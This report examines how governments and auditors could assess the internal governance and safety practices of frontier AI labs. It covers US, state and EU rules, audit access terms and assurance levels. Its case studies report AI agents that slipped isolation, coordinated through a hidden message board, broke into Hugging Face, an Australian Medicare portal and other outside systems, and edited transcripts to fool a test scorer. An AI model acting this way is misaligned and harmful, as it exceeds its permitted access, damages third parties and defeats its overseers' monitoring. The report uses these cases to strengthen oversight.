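### Voluntary agreements

The US government's model testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under President Biden, leading labs agreed to share details of their models with this office and to follow its guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Such agreements let officials see models and whatever documents the labs choose to provide.

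The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to examining the organization itself. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI) agreed to it in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines. By December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

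The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Each company hires its own auditor. Four weeks is a short time to negotiate what an auditor will see, so the first contracts may well give auditors little access. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

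### Laws in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance for carrying it out. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

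*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning for this design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The law is weaker on verification than on trust because it provides for no routine inspections and requires no outside audit, so the state mostly reads documents the labs write about themselves.

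SB 53's rules on staff reach furthest into a developer's organization. They forbid retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and who report serious dangers or violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report at least monthly, and brief directors and officers quarterly. An official could learn a great deal about a lab from how that channel works, but the law gives the state no standing right to inspect it.

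New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. Companies have similar written duties in New York and California, but New York may be better placed to ask about a developer's organization because bank examiners are used to judging management as well as accounts.

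The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. These powers over models and documents are strong, but the Act's provisions on such models do not expressly allow the Commission to enter a lab's offices or interview its engineers.

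The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act goes further, because companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assigning responsibility for risk at each level of management and to promoting a healthy risk culture. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. The Commission can reasonably ask signatories for evidence about their organizations, because they have made commitments about how they are organized. A company that has not signed must demonstrate compliance by other means.

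### Bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Who would examine labs or models | Power over releases | Status |
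|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Every advanced model would need approval before release | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators embedded in companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

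The SAFE AI Act would bring officials closest to the organization, since evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. The regulator could also require a lab to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and checking compliance would mean finding out who reviews what. But assessing a company involves more than testing its models, and without an explicit right to read decision records and question staff, government evaluators could spend a year in a lab and learn little about anything except the models. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, although emergency orders to halt would be available almost at once.

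The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, combined independent audits with duties that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September, the first time it had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators. The labs' support makes a law more likely to pass, but legislators should also expect to hear the labs' opinions about who counts as an independent auditor.

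### Terms to settle before work starts

Whichever route an agency uses, it should get certain terms in writing before anyone visits the lab. The most important is access to staff without managers or company lawyers present. Assessors should choose the interviewees themselves from a full staff list that includes contractors and recent leavers. An agency can't stop a company from briefing its employees, as Boeing's lawyers did before some employees met the FAA's expert panel, but it can require the company to hand over the briefing.

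The agreement should also list decision records by type: release approvals, waived tests, exceptions to the lab's own rules, incident reports, and the chat threads where people settled these matters. Asking only for "relevant documents" would let the lab decide what is relevant. Official minutes are not enough either. NASA's minutes of the Columbia mission team's meeting, for example, left out the foam strike. The lab should agree to preserve these records from the day it signs, since many companies delete chats automatically.

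Confidentiality has to protect two groups with different interests. One is the lab, which needs to protect its trade secrets and security details. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields, such as letting a few members of the team read sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly, which is riskier if the company under assessment made the model.

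Staff need to know that their managers will not see what they tell the assessor. Interview notes should stay with the assessor, and reports should leave out details that would identify a speaker, which is hard in a safety team of eight people. Assessors should not promise absolute secrecy, because a court or a congressional committee might obtain the notes.

Existing law gives staff some protection from retaliation. Employees of federal contractors can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to the officials who oversee the contract, and their employer may not punish them for it. SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents, so a software engineer on a product team might not qualify. The agreement should extend protection to everyone the assessors speak to. The lab should also waive any confidentiality or non-disparagement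 agreement that would prevent current or former staff from answering questions.

The right to publish also matters, and NASA's early reviews of SpaceX and Boeing largely lacked it. Anthropic's pledge in September 2026 was more generous. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the company promised evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish key findings without editorial control, including "the access they received or didn't receive". Disclosing access is valuable because a report that finds no problems means little if the assessor never saw the incident log.

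The lab should have a fixed period to correct factual errors and request the removal of secrets, and the published version should show where text was removed. The lab's board and the regulator should receive the full report. The parties should agree on who can end the assessment early. If the lab can end it early and does, the assessor should be free to tell the public.

### Four levels of assurance

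Two auditors can both report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. To make such reports comparable, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

They recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI, and propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, depends less on the company's own statements and considers risk across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors make still fewer assumptions as they examine the company's systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically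 or organizationally feasible yet.

An auditor's access can include the inside of the model, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much of each the auditor needs depends on the scope and level of the audit.

Suppose a company claims that it has never released a model over the objection of its head of safety. An AAL-1 auditor might only be able to report that the company made this claim and that its published procedure is consistent with it. An AAL-2 auditor could read the approval records and interview the current and previous heads of safety. An AAL-3 auditor might search the company's messages for objections missing from the official record. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nobody had deleted or forged the evidence, much as an arms inspector must with a hostile government.

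So to be of any value, an organizational assessment has to reach AAL-2, a higher level than labs typically allow today. An agency can require AAL-2 in a contract, but if it required AAL-4, nobody could supply it. The levels describe the quality of the evidence, not the safety of the lab. Auditors working at AAL-2 can still conclude that a company is dangerous, so a lab should not be able to advertise the level as a grade.

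The scheme is worth considering, although several of its authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. They acknowledge that the speed at which AI systems change is a problem at every level. An audit should therefore state the assumptions its findings depend on, and the findings should lapse when those assumptions fail. They propose examining slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, periodically and again after a major release or a serious incident.

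### Government staff as assessors

Government assessors have clear advantages. They can hold security clearances, the lab does not pay them, and a statute can give them powers that the lab cannot withdraw. But much can still go wrong, as the recent history of CAISSI shows.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $250,000 with overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center's director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and in November the center had no permanent leader. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and Congress had started asking why.

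Its independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but both describe moves toward White House supervision of the center's staff.

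Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money, which is a serious argument given the size of its budget. But extra money would not settle whether the center is independent. The White House negotiated the accord with the labs and wants the country to lead in AI, so it has reasons to prefer good news about them. NASA faced a similar conflict when the program that judged Starliner's safety also wanted Boeing to succeed. The end of publication is the more worrying sign, because outsiders can no longer compare the testers' findings with the government's actions.

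The center would also need different staff. Its work has been testing models, and a good model tester may not know how to interview a frightened employee or reconstruct a decision from six months of messages. NASA, the nuclear regulator and bank supervisors employ people who do this, and the center could borrow some of them.

### Private auditors and the dispute over METR

Private evaluators currently have the deepest access to a lab. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, could work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. According to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members have company hardware, workspace and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto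 what they publish. The aim is to narrow the gap between what the company and outsiders know about its systems.

Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement quickly raised questions about independence. The sharpest criticism came before the access began, when Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

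Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would generally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but the ties remain. An evaluator may hesitate to write that a friend ignored a warning. This matters more in an organizational assessment than in a model test because the assessment's findings are about people.

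Experts without such ties would be hard to find. One contributor to the California report that Ziosi co-wrote has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. A rule against all personal connections would exclude much of the field. An agency could instead bar people from assessing a lab where they have close friends or recently worked. It could also combine AI specialists with investigators from aviation or nuclear power who know nobody in the AI industry. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and industry jobs.

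Financial ties are a more familiar problem. Anthropic holds that evaluators should neither own equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. Yet it names Accenture as one of its evaluators, and in December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude models to business customers. A firm that profits when Claude sells well has a clearer conflict of interest than one whose staff know Anthropic's staff socially.

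Gyges' point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank cannot remove them. METR can publish what it sees, and a lab that expelled it would look bad. That pressure works as long as the public is paying attention. It is weakest in the case that matters most, when a lab is hiding something more damaging than the embarrassment of expelling METR.

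Six assessors with good access can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but they cannot watch a whole frontier lab. An agency that relies on their work should ask which of the lab's teams they did not visit.

### A mixed system

In a mixed system, private auditors do most of the assessment, while a public body accredits them, checks their quality and holds the legal powers. The United States uses this system for listed companies. The companies hire accounting firms to audit their books, and since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected those firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also recommend standardizing the terms of engagement so that labs cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

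How auditors get their work and pay may matter as much as who inspects them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

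This is unusually good evidence, because the plants under the old system provide a fair comparison. Part of it should carry over to AI labs, because a lab that cannot choose or pay its auditor has less influence over the result. The repeated measurements are harder to copy, because an interview cannot be repeated like a chimney sample once an engineer has given her account. A public body could still recheck the records or send a second team to interview different people.

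With only a handful of frontier labs and few qualified auditors, random assignment would often mean a choice between two or three firms. A mixed system can also blur responsibility, because after a disaster at an audited lab, the auditor can blame the standards and the regulator can blame the auditor. A public body as weak as CAISI was in 2026 could not supervise anyone.

A mixed system of government and private evaluators is the best option for most agencies, since neither group now has both authority and skill. An agency can set up a modest version without waiting for Congress by writing a contract under which it picks the auditor from an approved list, the lab pays a fixed fee through the agency, and the auditor must give the agency the full report first.

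### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Another weakness of every route that relies on buying power is that the buyer may use that power for purposes other than safety. The conflict between the Defense Department and Anthropic is the clearest example so far.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Department of Defense wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors in their Pentagon work. Officials more often apply that label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

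The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026, a federal judge in Northern California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic disagreed and was weighing its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

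The department has a reasonable argument that a military should not depend on a supplier that may object to how it uses the product. But it could have addressed that concern by buying from someone else. The designation also affected other companies' work for the Pentagon, and it labeled Anthropic a "risk" over a disagreement about terms of use. Nobody had assessed whether Anthropic notices danger or listens to its staff, so the label is not evidence either way about whether it can work safely.

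Other labs will have noticed. If a company expects an agency to use its disclosures against it in the next contract dispute, its lawyers will read every record before the assessors do, and its engineers will be careful in interviews. An agency can reduce this fear by publishing its safety criteria in advance, keeping the assessors separate from the officials who negotiate price and terms of use, and promising in the contract to use what they learn only to judge safety. That promise would bind the agency that signs it, but probably not Congress or the rest of the government, so it may not fully reassure a cautious lab.

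## Reading documents and tracing incidents

An agency can learn what a lab says it does from its policies and organization charts. To check whether the lab does it, assessors pick a few releases and incidents and follow each from the first warning to the final decision, through messages, minutes and tickets (engineers' records of a problem or task). This work is slow, but the documents that labs publish are a poor substitute for it.

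### What the company says it does

Assessors should start with five subjects, and note for each one which internal record could prove the official version wrong.

| Subject | What to look for | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the lab must do before it trains or releases a model, and where the text says "may" instead of "will" | The approval file for a recent model |
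| Organization chart | Whom the head of safety reports to, and who can overrule that person | Emails and chats from the week of a release |
| Halt authority | A named person, a deputy for nights and weekends, and who may approve a restart | The log of runs that staff stopped, or considered stopping |
| Incentive pay | Whether the people who approve releases earn more if a launch is on time | Their bonus targets |
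| Whistleblowing policy | Who receives a complaint about a senior manager | Dates and outcomes of past reports, without names |

A lab may have no single document that sets out who can halt a run. Its framework might reserve that power for the chief executive while its on-call manual gives it to any engineer, so an engineer at 3 a.m. has to guess which rule applies. Pay is easy to overlook because safety staff rarely handle it. If a vice president loses part of a bonus whenever a launch slips, that person has a financial incentive to approve launches, regardless of the commitments in the framework.

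The next step is to turn each promise into a claim the assessor can test. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to tell a designated officer that the company was breaking its own policy, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. An assessor can ask whether anyone has used either route and how long they waited for an answer.

Some promises are too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* tracked changes between versions and found that Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company gave a clear justification. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length. Weaker wording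 can be a sensible correction, so an assessor should ask to see the company's internal discussion of the change before drawing a conclusion.

### Two scorecards based mostly on public documents

For the framework study, researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, read the frameworks of 12 companies and scored each against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher drafted the scores for risks and safeguards, another drafted those for governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check their judgments.

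Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best existing passages combined would have scored 75. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The researchers suggest that labs could close much of the governance gap by adopting existing practices, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk still need to be invented.

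The scores for risk culture show the limits of the method. NVIDIA scored 75 percent for a passage on risk-aware work in its framework, which also described safety drills and interviews with engineering teams. Anthropic received 50 percent for mandatory training in information security, and xAI received 50 percent for a statement that it might survey employees about future AI developments. The researchers did not interview any employees, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI scored 75 percent for its commitments to disclose risks, yet it had released its Grok 4 model without the usual accompanying report, despite a promise to share test results. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

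The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies using their frameworks, other public evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, and a survey, which five of them completed. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

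Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Because the index considers conduct, a company can lose marks even when its written policy is good. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the company lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The index also raises the question of which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent, which would be a good question for an assessor to ask on site.

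The grades are also hard to use as evidence for other reasons. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. Two of the indicators are whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. These reflect a company's politics and openness more than what happens when an engineer reports a problem.

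The index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. But about a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence, a team at OpenAI had seen agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) exchanging unauthorized messages and getting onto the internet during training. The experts could not have known this unless OpenAI told them. They did recommend that OpenAI assess the risks of internal models before wide internal use, and the lack of such assessments was close to the weakness that caused trouble in July.

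### Choosing cases the company did not choose

A lab that chooses which examples assessors see will choose ones that make it look good. Assessors should therefore request complete, numbered lists before saying which cases they want. The lists should cover releases (including internal ones), changes to what a model is allowed to do, incident tickets (closed as well as open), tests that ended early, and exceptions to the lab's rules.

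Assessors should then check those lists against records that other departments keep for other purposes. Computing bills may show a training run that the safety team never logged. The system that pages on-call engineers may contain alerts that nobody opened a ticket for. One gap can be a clerical error, but several show that the lab does not know everything it is running.

Assessors should choose some of the cases deliberately: the most capable recent model, the worst incident, an alert that somebody closed without action, and a launch the lab delayed for safety reasons. The delayed launch matters because it can show halt authority working. Assessors should draw the rest at random after the lab has handed over the lists.

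Assessors can use a small random sample to find common problems, but not to rule out rare ones. If a lab skipped a required test in one release out of ten, a sample of five releases would have only a 41 percent chance of including one of those releases (1 − 0.9^5). The assessors would need to sample 22 to raise that chance to 90 percent. If the team can trace perhaps six cases in depth, it would do better to spend its remaining time quickly checking one item, such as the date of the final approval, across many releases.

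### Following a case from warning to decision

For each case, the assessors can work through these steps:

1. Look for the earliest sign of the problem, including in the weeks before the official start of the incident. The company sets that start date when it opens a ticket, and someone may have noticed earlier.
2. Build a timeline from system timestamps in a single time zone. Beside each event, write who knew about it that day and what they did.
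3. Follow the warning from person to person until it reaches somebody with the authority to act, or stops.
4. Identify the decision, who made it, and which facts and options that person had at the time.
5. Compare the formal file with the messages around it, and look for objections or test results that appear in only one of them.
6. Compare the decision with the rules in force that day, since the lab may have rewritten them afterward.
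7. Check each corrective action in the working system. A ticket marked "done" may mean only that somebody wrote a plan.
8. Show the draft timeline to the people in it and let them correct it.

The fourth step guards against hindsight bias. An alert that looks decisive in a timeline may have been one of 300 that day, so the assessors should read some of the alerts around it before they blame the engineer who closed it.

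Assessors should pay particular attention to signs that a lab has accepted a risk without finding its cause, as NASA did with the "unexplained anomaly" in Starliner's thrusters. Engineers can reasonably close a ticket when they cannot reproduce a fault, but a fourth ticket closed this way for the same fault should worry an assessor. Assessors should also check whether the lab cut evaluations short by comparing the tests in the plan with those in the results. If they differ, someone should have signed off on the difference before the release. A broken test is a good reason for a difference if the file records it.

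Meeting minutes can omit dissent. They might record unanimous approval a day after a researcher wrote in a chat that the model wasn't ready. If a lab with thousands of staff has no recorded objection in a year, probably either its records are incomplete or its staff are reluctant to object. Overdue fixes are easier to spot, although some managers move deadlines so that no fix becomes overdue. Assessors can count these changes in each ticket's edit history.

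### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well models with reduced safeguards could find and exploit security flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the events, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives enough detail to trace them in part.

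| Date | Event | Who knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages on a shared software server and reach the internet | An internal team saw one agent doing such things | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
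| July 5 | Responders find that agents had taken control of the server, which had failed the night before | Leaders of the response did not grasp the message board's existence or significance | Staff rebuilt the server, and security tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None |
| July 17 | OpenAI learns that Hugging Face has announced a breach | Staff who dealt with Hugging Face as a supplier | They asked whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
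| July 19–21 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | Security staff, then executives | OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face and made a public statement |

At least two groups of employees had seen the message board before July 5, but the people leading the response that day did not understand what it was. This gap in knowledge resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

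An assessor should spend the most time on the advice of June 27, because it was the company's best opportunity to prevent the break-in. The assessor should find out who gave the advice, whether that person had the authority to order a halt or could only offer an opinion, whether a written rule described when to stop a test, and whether anyone told the researchers who owned the run. The restart needs the same scrutiny, because the technical report covers it in one sentence and does not name the person who approved it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the June 27 advice, but it appears in only one paragraph, and both the report's closing table of key events and the blog post's timeline omit it.

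The response on July 19 was better, but still slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version and shut it down on July 29. Assessors should therefore check the working system to confirm that a corrective action has been carried out.

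OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also now requires software to monitor models' written reasoning in the kind of test that went wrong. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

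An agency can easily check the 30-minute rule by requesting every severe alert since August, with the times of the page and the pause. Some of the other changes were less advanced than the technical report's heading, "Changes made", suggested. The report described what the new protocol "will" do and a framework that OpenAI "is developing". An assessor should ask for the finished documents and for the first cases in which staff used them.

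### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They read from a collection of about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

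This investigation was unusually open, but it examined the models rather than the company. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how the company had investigated the problem and planned to fix it. METR could describe the general terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR reports that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

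METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. An assessor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The investigators originally planned a single two-day visit. They made a second because they had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and a third, with a broader set of transcripts, because they had concerns about completeness. An agency should plan for similar follow-up. Agents had also made small-scale changes to about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, mostly to mislead the scorer, so assessors should rely on logs that the models could not access when they examine important events.

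A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized the investigation's scope, objecting to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and calling for access like that of US crash investigators. METR itself has called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would trace misbehavior to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. For an organizational assessment, they would also have to cover the May sighting and the June 27 advice.

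Public officials have other ways to get such records. CyberScoop reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. A subpoena can compel a company to produce documents, but it also brings in lawyers, and engineers may then write less down.

### The late notice to Australia

Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

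OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of what the company called billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The 55 or so days before August 12 therefore reflect a failure to detect the breach, and the next 29 a decision about when to report it. They call for different remedies, so an assessor should not treat the whole delay as one failure. (California's law allows 15 days for the incidents it covers, though this may not have been one.)

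Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it waited so it could finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, and that it accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That motive is plausible, and delay is not unique to AI labs. NASA, for example, was slow to classify the Starliner mishap. But OpenAI's explanation does not identify who decided to wait, or whether anyone argued for telling agencies sooner. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Either Altman knew and chose not to raise it, or news of a break-in at a foreign government's website had not reached him in about three weeks. Internal messages could quickly show which happened.

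How the warning was sent matters as well as when. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the flaw nine days after the email, and Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, although the company had offered a briefing. A government that wants prompt notice should give each lab a phone number that somebody answers even at night, and should test that the number works.

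OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for the breach and for the company's response to it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in October. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that he promised immediate incident reporting. To check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, an assessor would need the date on which it first recorded each later incident, because a company can meet any deadline that starts when it decides an event is an incident.

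### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents. British government testers reported a separate incident, which is not one of the four.

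That assessment is about the models. To trace the organization's role, assessors would start with the internet connection and find out who set up the tests, who checked that they were sealed off, and what made staff confident enough to tell a model that nothing it touched was real. They would then establish when each break-in happened and when anyone at Anthropic first saw signs of it. If the same faulty setup caused several incidents, they should ask why the first did not prompt a check that would have prevented the others.

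Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic may have gone back through old logs after seeing what happened to OpenAI, which would be to its credit, but the dates alone don't prove it. In October, Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorized contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The value of that assurance depends on how many transcripts Anthropic had kept, how it searched them, and whether the search would have caught a known case.

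### What published accounts leave out

All these accounts have gaps that an outsider cannot fill. The companies chose when each story begins, and they mostly refer to teams rather than individuals. The accounts include almost no internal objections, which could mean that nobody objected or that nobody published the objections. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report omitted even the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI also says its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its lawyers. A lab may argue that legal privilege covers such work, so an agency should settle in its access agreement which parts of an investigation it will see.

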